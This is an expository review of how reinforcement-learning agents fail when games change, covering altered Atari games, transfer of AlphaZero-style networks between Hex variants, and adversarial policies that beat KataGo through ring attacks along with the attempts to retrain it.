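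The reason IMPALA held up better than PPO is also unclear. Blüml and colleagues suggest features of its training method, but they also conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its algorithm. The main text of their paper implies that PPO used the classic small convolutional network, while the appendix describes an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network can hardly explain the gap.

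The human results also need to be interpreted with care. The 128 participants were spread over 15 games, so each game had only eight or nine players and the confidence intervals are wide. In Frostbite, the average of 7,540 has a 95% confidence interval from 1,369 to 15,306. Everyone played the original first, so part of the improvement may come from practice. The Freeway instructions also told players that all the cars would be stopped, but the agents weren't told this. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Pong they improved by 55% on the study's measure, but this was only three points on the scoreboard, and they still lost heavily.

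Two of the 15 changes do not look like simplifications. In Bank Heist, where the player robs banks and escapes the police, the variation replaced two banks with police cars, and people did slightly worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, the variation changed the maze, and people did clearly worse, perhaps because they were tired or had settled on a safe route through the old one. Their performance fell by 37%, still much less than any agent's (IMPALA's fell by 87% and PPO's by 98%).

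### Points for punching monkeys

The largest collapse in the table is in Kangaroo, and it has a different cause from the one in Pong. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs through a level to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Reaching the joey earns points, but so do collecting fruit and punching monkeys. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, the way to the joey is safe, and people scored about five times as much, but the pixel-based agents all scored between 0 and 81. Blüml and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey.

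Punching monkeys is a proxy goal if the designers wanted a rescue, but it isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because it did earn points. Further training under the same scoring rules would not discourage the behavior.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

A pixel-based agent playing Pong receives a grid of brightness values rather than the ball and two paddles a person sees. Several research groups have therefore built object-based agents, which receive a description of the objects on the screen. This may be a list of positions and sizes, or a mask, which is a simplified picture that marks where the objects are.

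Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Changing colours had little effect on their scores. An agent that saw only a black-and-white mask scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its figure was red, and it went from 259 to 256 in Breakout when the paddle and ball were made red. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, new colours cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while the mask-based agent's score went from 7,958 to 7,850. The mask-based agent's starting score may be lower partly because it trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

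The same mask-based agent did much worse when the changes affected how a game plays. Its score fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway with the cars stopped, from 290 to 4 in Frostbite with the floes still, and from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo without the monkeys. The best object-based agents chose their moves with a decision tree, a readable series of tests on the objects' properties, and lost less than 30% of their scores in 9 of the 15 games.

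Removing colour from the input prevents the agent from depending on it, but the object description still includes the height of the opponent's paddle, which still matches the ball's. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) points out that describing a game as objects does not remove a correlation between two of them. Even so, the mask-based agent's score in Pong dropped only from 19 to 12 against the frozen opponent. It seems to have relied on the opponent less than the ordinary PPO agent did, although its input included both paddles.

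### Easy for people, strange for the agent

A change that makes a game easier for people may produce images unlike any in the 200 million frames the agent trained on. The agent can respond badly to such images even if it never relied on a shortcut.

Some evidence for this objection comes from the same group of researchers. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games as new programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers tried to reproduce the original games faithfully, but they did not expect an agent trained in one simulator to carry over directly to the other, because small differences in implementation or random number generation are enough to upset its play. If a close copy of a game can disrupt an agent, a lower score in a simplified game does not prove that the agent learned a shortcut.

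Blüml and colleagues answer that people mostly maintain or improve their scores in these variations, so the agents must fail because of what they learned and not because the tasks are harder. They also concede that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to interpret the size of a drop in score. Their comparison with people addresses difficulty but not unfamiliarity, because people had seen red objects and parked cars long before the experiment and the agents had not.

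The objection is stronger in some games than in others. In Boxing, the PPO agent with the red figure did about as well as a random player. That looks like the general breakdown that Langosco and colleagues distinguish from competent pursuit of a wrong goal. PPO agents receive the screen in greyscale, so the network received the red figure as an unfamiliar shade of grey.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. When all the cars stood still in one arrangement, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8. In another arrangement, labelled "edge", presumably because the cars stood at the side of the screen, it rose to 39. Motionless cars were equally new to the agent in both cases, so their novelty alone can't explain the drop. The agent may have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, which always worked in training but never works with parked cars. The scores are consistent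 with this explanation, but they aren't a test of it.

Unfamiliar scenes can even raise an agent's score. When the researchers made the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner stay still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, though PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle is normally at about the ball's height, and the test breaks that link. A more exact test would hold the opponent's paddle at various heights while the ball approached at a different height. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should tend to move to that paddle's height, while an agent that is merely confused by an unfamiliar picture should not.

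The original HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in its working memory. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their positions are not stored there. JAXtari's rewritten code can move the ladders, change the rewards, or turn bonuses into penalties. When its developers trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified ones, the agents mostly did worse and rarely improved. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by other researchers, uses the HackAtari variations to test object-based agents trained on 13 games.

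### Removing the misleading clue

Delfosse and colleagues, whose 2024 study exposed the Pong shortcut, also offered a correction by building agents that choose their moves in steps a person can inspect. The first step lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network then learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree. The tree shows whether a move depends on the ball or on the opponent's paddle.

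An expert can then remove any relation that the agent should not use. For Pong, the researchers suggest removing the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, so that the agent has to position itself using other information, such as the distance to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that this kind of guidance corrected the problem in the altered versions of Pong. Across nine Atari games, their readable agents scored about as well as pixel-based agents trained for the same 20 million frames, or better.

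Pruning would not help in Kangaroo, where the unwanted behaviour earns real points. For such cases the method lets an expert add a reward of their own:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …,

where each g is a relation, such as the distance between the agent and some object, and each α is a weight that the expert chooses. A negative weight on a distance, for instance, rewards the agent for staying close. Guided agents in Kangaroo achieved a level-completion score of 100% when the researchers tested them on the intended goal.

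This correction requires a reliable way to extract the objects, which these experiments did with existing software for Atari. It also requires someone who can recognise the misleading relation, which is easier in Pong than in a game with dozens of objects. The relation may also have a proper use, since a good Pong player wants to know where the opponent is in order to aim past it. Because the pruning guides the agent's learning from the start, it prevents the habit but does not show how to remove it from an agent that has already been trained.

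Dillies and colleagues tried to automate the expert's part. Their program, COMET, looks for a game's rules by recording the console's memory during play and searching for short formulas that predict each value from the others. For example, it can find that the ball's next height is its present height plus its vertical speed. An agent that planned with such rules could predict the ball's movement from its speed, regardless of where the opponent's paddle is.

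COMET is designed to protect agents from misleading correlations. After one episode of human play, about 8,000 steps, it had correctly identified most of the relevant memory cells in Pong. But it had also picked up a misleading correlation from the same pair of objects, the ball and the opponent's paddle. It concluded that the paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. Its search favours simpler formulas than the real rule, which compares the two objects' heights and moves the paddle accordingly.

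More recorded play of the same kind probably wouldn't correct this, since the two speeds match in the vast majority of steps. Dillies and colleagues instead propose changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the opponent's movement rule changes with it. They made such changes by hand to check COMET's results and planned to build them into the program. They did not train an agent on the extracted rules, so they have proposed but not tested that the rules would help an agent play.

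### Training further in another mode

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling took a more direct approach in their 2018 study by fine-tuning a DQN agent in a different mode of the same game. Many Atari games came with several modes and difficulty settings, so the researchers could change a game without editing it. Besides the zero-shot failures, they studied regularisation, which restrains a network during training so that it fits the practice games less closely. They used two common forms: dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, and a penalty for large weights.

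Regularisation helped DQN learn features that were useful beyond the original game mode. The agents could not use their earlier training well at first, but fine-tuning these features let them learn similar modes with considerably less practice.

Regularisation might not have prevented the Pong shortcut. A penalty on large weights contains no information about which object matters, and the opponent's paddle is a simple and reliable clue as long as the opponent plays normally. Fine-tuning against a frozen opponent would provide that information, because an agent that followed the paddle would lose points. Such retraining is now fast. A PPO agent in JAXtari can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single processor, or in less than 17 minutes if it receives objects instead.

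### Games designed to mislead

An agent can also learn a habit that lowers its score when nothing in the game changes. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent on small games whose rewards lead agents away from the best strategy. In one game, Flower, the agent collects flowers that are worth more the longer they grow, up to 10 points. Its score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then fell as it began collecting them so quickly that they had no time to grow.

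In Invest, the agent can give 3 points to a banker, who returns 5 after 30 time steps. All five trained agents learned to give the banker points, run to a far corner, wait there for the return and run back. Some always waited in the top corner and others in the bottom one. The corner had no effect on the return, but getting there took about as long as the delay, so arriving predicted the reward. The agents could have reinvested sooner by standing beside the banker, but they had settled into a routine that earned reasonably many points, much like the corridor agent that kept collecting 3 points when 10 were available.

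## Hex and its variants: moving a trained network to a game with different rules

In the CoinRun and Atari experiments, researchers moved objects or changed how the objects behaved, but the way to earn points mostly stayed the same. Variants of the board game Hex keep the board and the stones but change what counts as winning, so a position that looks just like one from training can require a different move. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested how well trained networks transfer across such changes in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, using Hex, two of its relatives and a range of other board games.

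### One board, three ways to decide the winner

A Hex board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 along each side. Each player owns two opposite sides. The players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. The first player to join their two sides with a chain of neighbouring stones wins. A full board always contains such a chain for exactly one player, so Hex has no draws.

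Misère Hex inverts the result: whoever completes a chain loses.

In Diagonal Hex, players still aim to join two sides of the board, but a stone links to stones in the six cells just beyond its neighbours, each one cell edge away from it, instead of to stones in the neighbouring cells. If each cell is labelled with the remainder when its column number minus its row number is divided by 3, a diagonal link always joins two cells with the same label, while neighbouring cells always have different labels. Two stones side by side, the basic unit of a chain in Hex, can therefore never belong to the same chain in Diagonal Hex. A full board can also leave both players unconnected, so draws are possible.

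The two games still have something in common. In Hex, two stones in the diagonal position have two cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and connect the stones. Hex players call this a bridge and rely on it constantly.

### Search guided by a network

The agents in these experiments follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One neural network has two outputs. The policy output gives each possible move a probability of being a good choice, and the value output estimates who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead. On each iteration it follows a line of play from the current position, at every step choosing the move a with the highest score, which in the standard form is

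score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value so far after move a, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of iterations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that continued with a, and c is a constant. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes the estimate in the average of every move that led there. If the line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the true result instead. After the last iteration, the agent normally plays the move the search tried most often.

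The agent trains by self-play. The policy output learns to match how often the search tried each move, and the value output learns to predict who won. Soemers and colleagues used 400 search iterations per move in training and 800 in their evaluation games.

### Matching the inputs and outputs of two games

To copy a network into another game, the researchers had to fit it to a new board and sometimes to new pieces. They used only convolutional layers, whose filters work on a board of any size. For the value output, the network pools its results over the whole board into a fixed-size set of numbers. Gao, Yan and colleagues had used a similar approach in Hex alone and found that a network trained on one board size played effectively on larger and smaller boards without fine-tuning.

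Pieces and moves need more care. The network receives a position as a stack of grids, called channels. One channel marks the first player's stones, another the second player's, and others show whose turn it is or where the last move went. Soemers and colleagues took their games from Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in a common language and builds these channels in a consistent way. They matched the channels of the old and new games by what each one records:

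- Channels for the turn, the last moves and similar facts match directly.
- Channels for pieces match if the pieces have the same name. Otherwise the program compares the written rules for each piece and picks the nearest.
- If the new game has a channel with no counterpart, its weights start at zero for a zero-shot test and at random values for fine-tuning.
- Move channels match one to one if both games consist of placing stones, or if both consist of moving pieces. Between the two types, the program copies much less or copies one set of weights several times.

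The researchers designed this procedure to be exactly right when the old and new games are the same game written down in two ways. Hex and Misère Hex are different games written down in the same way, so every channel matches and all 222,464 weights carry over unchanged. The network's input does not show that the aim is now different.

### Twenty hours, then twenty more

For the main comparison, Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 39 variants of nine board games, for 20 hours each on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores. In the zero-shot test, they moved each network to every other variant of the same game and had it play 300 games against the network trained on that variant from the start. They then trained the moved network on the new variant for another 20 hours and repeated the match. They did the same between different games, such as between Diagonal Hex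 and Hex or among four forms of shogi. A later summary, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024), describes 150 pairs of variants, each tested in both directions, although the 2021 tables contain 150 results with the two directions counted separately.

A score of 50% means the moved network and the fresh one are equally strong. After fine-tuning, both have trained for 20 hours on the new game, but the moved network has also trained for 20 hours on another game. A score well below 50% is therefore negative transfer. Over 300 games, chance can shift a score by about six points either way. Some scores, such as 45.17%, work out to a half-integer number of wins, so a draw evidently counts as half a win.

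| Trained on | Moved to | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 9×9 | Hex 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex 13×13 | Hex 9×9 | 0.67% | 27.67% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 86.67% |
| Hex 11×11 | Misère Hex 11×11 | 0% | 98.33% |
| Hex 19×19 | Misère Hex 11×11 | 0% | 3.33% |
| Misère Hex 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | 0% | 45.33% |
| Diagonal Hex 7×7 | Hex 13×13 | 0% | 99.33% |
| Diagonal Hex 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | 0% | 6.33% |
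| Diagonal Hex 13×13 | Hex 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

The most striking successes came from moving networks to a larger board. Networks trained on 9×9 and 11×11 Hex won every game on the 13×13 and 19×19 boards against networks that had trained there, partly because those opponents were weak. On a large board, each network calculation takes longer, the game program runs more slowly and games last more turns, so an agent gets less training in 20 hours. An agent trained on a small board had therefore learned more about Hex before they played each other.

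The same caution applies to the 97% scored by the network moved from Minishogi, a 5×5 form of shogi (Japanese chess), to the full 9×9 game. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has one kind of piece and never returns captured pieces to play, scored 52.67% against the dedicated shogi network, so the dedicated network can't have been very good. When both networks had equal width, the fine-tuned Minishogi network scored 65.33%.

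When the rules differed more, zero-shot scores were mostly near zero. Networks moved between Hex and Misère Hex, in either direction, won none of 3,000 games. But zero-shot scores poorly predicted scores after fine-tuning. In Breakthrough, a racing game with pawn-like pieces, networks trained on hexagonal boards at first won at most 0.67% of their games on square boards. After 20 hours of fine-tuning, they scored between 51.67% and 95.33%.

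### A position where the winning move loses

A 3×3 board is enough to show what goes wrong in Misère Hex. Red owns the top and bottom sides, and Blue owns the left and right. Each row is shifted half a cell to the right of the one above. It is Red's turn, and only c2 and b3 are empty.

```
a1 Blue    b1 Red     c1 Blue
      a2 Red     b2 Red     c2 empty
            a3 Blue    b3 empty   c3 Blue
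```

Red has a chain from the top side to b2, and a red stone on b3 would extend it to the bottom. A blue stone on b3 would join a3 to c3 and connect the left side to the right. A good Hex network recognises all of this, and it is still true in Misère Hex.

With only b3 and c2 empty and Red to move, Red wins ordinary Hex by playing b3 and loses by playing c2, because Blue then takes b3. In Misère Hex, b3 loses immediately because it completes Red's chain. Playing c2 wins, because Blue must then fill b3 and complete Blue's own chain. A network trained on ordinary Hex gives b3 a high probability and c2 a low one. It also evaluates the position after c2 as a loss for Red, although it is a win in Misère Hex.

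With so few empty cells, the search would correct both mistakes. It would try b3 first, reach the end of the game and receive the true result, a loss. After a few more iterations it would find that c2 forces Blue to connect. On an 11×11 board with most of its 121 cells empty, 800 iterations seldom reach the end of a game, so nearly all the values in the search come from the network, and the search favors the moves that best help it connect.

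Connecting wins in Hex, so an agent that learns to connect has not learned a shortcut in the sense used for CoinRun. The agent carries this behaviour into the new game, where connecting loses. Its skill makes the problem worse, because it connects efficiently.

### Most of the Hex knowledge was worth keeping

Networks trained on ordinary Hex won no games when first moved to Misère Hex, which exactly reverses the goal. They could learn the new goal by playing against themselves, because every game ended with a correct result under the new rules. After 20 hours of self-play, the network from 11×11 Hex won 98.33% of its games against a network trained from scratch on Misère Hex with the same amount of training, and the network from 9×9 Hex won 93.67%.

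The likely reason is that low-level features remain useful. A network that has learned which stones form a chain, and how close each player is to connecting, mainly has to learn that these facts now have the opposite consequence. In a further experiment that supports this, Soemers and colleagues reset the last convolutional layers before the policy and value outputs to random values before fine-tuning, and kept the rest. The network from 11×11 Hex still scored 93% and the one from 9×9 Hex 96.33%, so most of the advantage must have been in the layers they kept.

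The researchers evaluated each fine-tuned network only in its new game, so how well these networks could still play ordinary Hex is unknown.

The same rule change went badly for the network trained on the 19×19 board, which scored 3.33% after fine-tuning. Resetting its last layers did not help (0.67%). The network was also useless at first in ordinary Hex on smaller boards, but fine-tuning raised its score to 44.67% on the 11×11 board and 82.33% on the 13×13 board, so the harm lasted only when both the board and the goal changed.

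### Why did Diagonal Hex do lasting harm?

The worst results came from moving Diagonal Hex networks to Hex. Of the 30 combinations of five Diagonal Hex networks and six Hex variants, including Misère Hex, 12 scored below 30% after fine-tuning. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different, or that the value output may have learned to predict draws, which are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

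A second set of results in the appendix of their paper helps to judge both. The researchers repeated the transfers between different games after adjusting the width of the moved network to match its new opponent. Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already have the same number of weights, so the adjustment should change nothing for this pair, and the second set is effectively a repeat.

| Diagonal Hex board | To Hex 11×11 | To Hex 13×13 | To Misère Hex 11×11 |
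|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 15.33%, then 56.33% | 99.33%, then 99.67% | 48.67%, then 8.67% |
| 9×9 | 19.00%, then 42.00% | 100%, then 98.67% | 53.33%, then 40.00% |
| 11×11 | 6.33%, then 42.33% | 97.33%, then 87.00% | 23.00%, then 20.67% |
| 13×13 | 5.33%, then 8.33% | 0%, then 0% | 0.67%, then 1.33% |
| 19×19 | 28.67%, then 28.33% | 0%, then 0% | 1.67%, then 2.00% |

Some of the harm was bad luck in a single training run. When the run was repeated with nothing else changed, the network from 7×7 Diagonal Hex went from 15.33% to 56.33% on the 11×11 Hex board. The networks from the 13×13 and 19×19 boards, however, failed nearly as badly both times.

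The difference in connection rules can't by itself explain this pattern, because it is the same in every row. Yet on the 13×13 Hex board, three of the networks won almost every game and two won none. Transfer can also do lasting harm when the rules stay the same. The network from 19×19 Diagonal Hex scored 0% after it was moved to 11×11 Diagonal Hex and fine-tuned there.

In Broken Line, a game designed for these experiments, players try to complete a line of stones, but only diagonal lines count. Moving networks trained on it to six ordinary line games did no severe harm, and the lowest score across both sets of results was 45.67%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a diagonal line also wins in games such as Gomoku, whereas no link in Diagonal Hex is a link in Hex.

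The explanation based on draws could fit the table if draws were much more common on the 13×13 and 19×19 boards. Soemers and colleagues don't report how often each variant ended in a draw, though the half-points in their tables show at least one draw on every size of Diagonal Hex board. If false expectations of a draw were confined to the end of the value output, resetting the last layers should help. The researchers tried this reset only between variants of one game, and it raised the 19×19 Diagonal Hex network's score on the 11×11 board from 0% to just 6.5%.

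A third possibility is that the large-board networks were poor to begin with. On their own boards, the 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex networks lost nearly every game to networks trained only on smaller boards. A network moved to a new game generates its own practice games, so a poor starting policy also produces poor training data. Soemers and colleagues gave this as their reason for trying the reset, and it could explain why starting from such a network is worse than starting from random weights. But it doesn't explain every result, because the network from 13×13 Hex was also weak on its own board and still reached 57.33% in Misère Hex.

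A more direct test would be to train several networks on each Diagonal Hex board until they were equally strong, record the share of draws, and then move them all to Hex. If the harm still rose with the share of draws, the next step would be to examine the value output. Researchers would also need to rule out a loss of the ability to learn, which is the subject of the later Atari experiments.

### Reading the rules before reusing the lesson

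Soemers and colleagues' program ignored the rules for winning when it copied weights. Two earlier projects at the University of Texas had made more use of rules. Both were in general game playing, where a program receives the formal description of a game it has never seen and must play without human help. In *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (Banerjee and Stone, 2007), an agent learned 12 patterns in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each pattern described only which wins, losses and draws lay within the next two moves, such as a fork that leaves the opponent no defence, so it could apply to any two-player game. The patterns gave the agent a head start in small versions of Connect-4, Go and Othello. But against a fairly sensible opponent, a learner that looked equally far ahead and assumed best play did even better. The values the agent had learned for the patterns helped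 in Othello against opponents that played randomly or badly, because it had learned them against the same kind of opponent.

Kuhlmann and Stone's *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games* (2007) deals with inverted goals explicitly. Their program turned a game's rules into a graph and compared it with graphs of altered versions of games it had already learned. If the new game matched an old one with winning and losing swapped, the program replaced each old value V with 100 − V. The values ran from 0 to 100 and applied to positions just after a player's own move.

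The 3×3 board shows one position where flipping the Hex value works and one where it fails. After Red plays c2, the Hex value for Red is 0, and the flipped value, 100, is correct in Misère Hex. One move earlier, after Blue's last move, the Hex value for Blue is 0 because Red will play b3 and win. Flipping gives 100, but in Misère Hex Red will play c2 instead and Blue will lose, so the true value is still 0. The flipped value is right only if the opponent keeps choosing the moves of the old game. Kuhlmann and Stone used the flipped values only as a starting point for further learning, which would have to correct such cases.

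In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) credit this line of work with good results but note that it relied on low-level features, small games and a few types of game pair. They also object that the description language used in 2007 defines every game from scratch, with no shared concepts to match between games. They present Ludii, which they developed, as the remedy.

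In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher also tested AlphaZero-style networks on games with inverted goals. They measured how many rounds of training an agent needed before it could win a set number of 50 games against a standard search program. A network trained on Breakthrough needed 150 rounds to learn the inverted version, compared with 1,500 for one trained from scratch. Connect-4 with an inverted goal was harder. It helped to start from a partly trained network, which they reasoned has "less information to unlearn", and to reset the layer that chooses moves. But for close variants, fully trained networks with all their weights intact did best.

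The most reliable method tested was to train one network on the play of several experts, each from a different variant, and use that network as the starting point. It beat every other form of transfer in 14 of the 16 variants where it was tried. It still did harm in inverted Connect-4 when none of the experts had played an inverted game. In Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, the harm was no longer noticeable once the experts included one with an inverted goal. As with the misplaced coins in CoinRun, the agent adapted better when its earlier training had included cases where the usual aim was wrong.

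## Go: retraining KataGo after opponents found a standing error

An agent can also fail when the rules and board stay the same, if it meets an opponent unlike any it has trained against. The best-studied example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured and removed from the board. Much of the skill is in judging which groups can be captured.

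Like the Hex agents, KataGo combines an AlphaZero-style network with search. Its search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of search iterations it runs before each move.

### What self-play leaves untested

KataGo learns by playing against copies of itself, so a weakness that no copy exploits goes uncorrected. If it misjudges a kind of position that arises in one self-play game out of 10,000, the error can affect at most 0.01% of self-play results. But an opponent that steers every game into such a position can use the error to win nearly every time.

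In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a circular result at the highest level of Go: their program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat their program. This was unexpected because idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and earlier work had argued that circular results become rarer as players improve.

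This program, called an adversary, trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and played against stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but lost all 1,000 games against a version protected by a hand-written rule against premature passing. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected version, and this one found an error that has been much harder to correct.

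### Groups that form a ring

The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

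The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The error is not limited to KataGo, since the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

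### The leading account of the error

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation for the error in a 2023 comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, also titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional layer only combines information from nearby points, so the network may count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. In his example, a stone with 1 liberty of its own receives a count of 3 from the east, so it passes 4 to the west.

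This method counts each stone's liberties once in a line or a branching group, but in a ring it can count them twice, because the same liberties can reach a stone from both directions. If a ring has 3 liberties, a stone with none of its own would receive 3 from each side, for a total of 6. A ring about to be captured would then look safe.

Wu estimated that such a method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, because large rings rarely matter in ordinary play. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. If it is, the method is a shortcut in the same sense as "go right" in CoinRun.

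The evidence that the ring itself matters is stronger than the evidence for this way of counting. Wu reports in a further comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that many misjudgements disappear when he edits the position to break the ring, even if he keeps the position's other tactical features. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) show another network misjudging an 11×11 position. Black is winning, but the network gives White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. After they swap one stone to break the ring, it correctly gives White 1.7%.

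### Three attempts at correction

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and he raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 search visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the corrected networks, it won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

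Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network. Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, which cut the adversary's win rate to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of games against that network.

The December 2023 network also made a different error. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then becomes alive. This adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. KataGo's training also came to include positions from the adversary's games, and the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

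For the second correction, Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and retraining and ran it for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the retrained network. Finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

The network quickly learned to beat each adversary and kept beating the earlier ones, whose games were still in its training data. The final network remained superhuman, though the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games. But when the researchers trained the adversary once more, it won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits. They also trained a separate adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to attack rings. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at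 4,096.

If convolution causes the miscounting, a network without convolution might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer, but after further training against it, the adversary won 78%.

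| Correction | Adversary from before the correction | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions, network of December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| More known positions, network of May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

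The 2.5% in the last row is weak evidence of robustness, since the original adversary did about as badly against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional program that nobody had corrected. The same caution applies to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Its design, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the original adversary's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%, but this figure does not measure how well an adversary trained against the new design would do.

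The transformer's failure shows that convolution isn't a necessary cause, but Wu's counting method could still be one, because a transformer could learn a similar method. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, and *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, also mentions the dynamics of the game.

### Did the corrections remove the error or only its known forms?

A person who understands one ring attack can defend against almost all of them, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time. The corrected networks did not learn a defense that general. Over the nine rounds, the adversary changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and each change brought back at least some of its wins. The last adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received a different correction.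 It had never trained against that network, so the network evidently still shared a weakness with the one it had trained against.

However, the corrections did more than make the network memorise positions. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a ring position with its activity after they changed one stone to break the ring. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions had altered those channels in a similar way. In the repeated rounds, successive networks also improved against an adversary that none of them had trained against, but only until the fourth round.

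One adversary trained against a corrected KataGo built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer variants still worked. The corrections seem to have narrowed the error without removing it. In CoinRun, making 2% of the levels ones with misplaced coins helped much more, but those coins could be anywhere in the level, while KataGo's examples came from the few kinds of attack already known. The adversaries that chose levels in the maze experiments also had an easier task than a Go adversary, which has to learn a whole strategy for reaching the bad position. They only had to find levels in which an agent did badly.

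### Would more search or training be enough?

Letting KataGo search more might be enough to prevent these errors. Every adversary did worse as KataGo searched more, and some nearly stopped winning. One that beat the nine-round network in 91% of games at 512 visits won only 5% at 4,096. The transformer's mistake on the 11×11 board also disappeared with search, and at 2,048 visits its estimate of White's chance of winning was only 6.5%. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board* suggests that the gift attack and one of the later ring attacks work by delaying the damage until just beyond what the network can predict.

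This explanation fits those attacks better than it fits the strongest ring attacks, which still won 42% to 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that a corrected network needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search was fixed, even though those adversaries play ordinary Go badly.

The adversaries' wins did not depend entirely on their own search either. With that search turned off, the three adversaries that depended most on KataGo searching little still won 13% to 29% of games. Search might otherwise have explained the wins, because the adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512 in some tests, and could have been looking further ahead.

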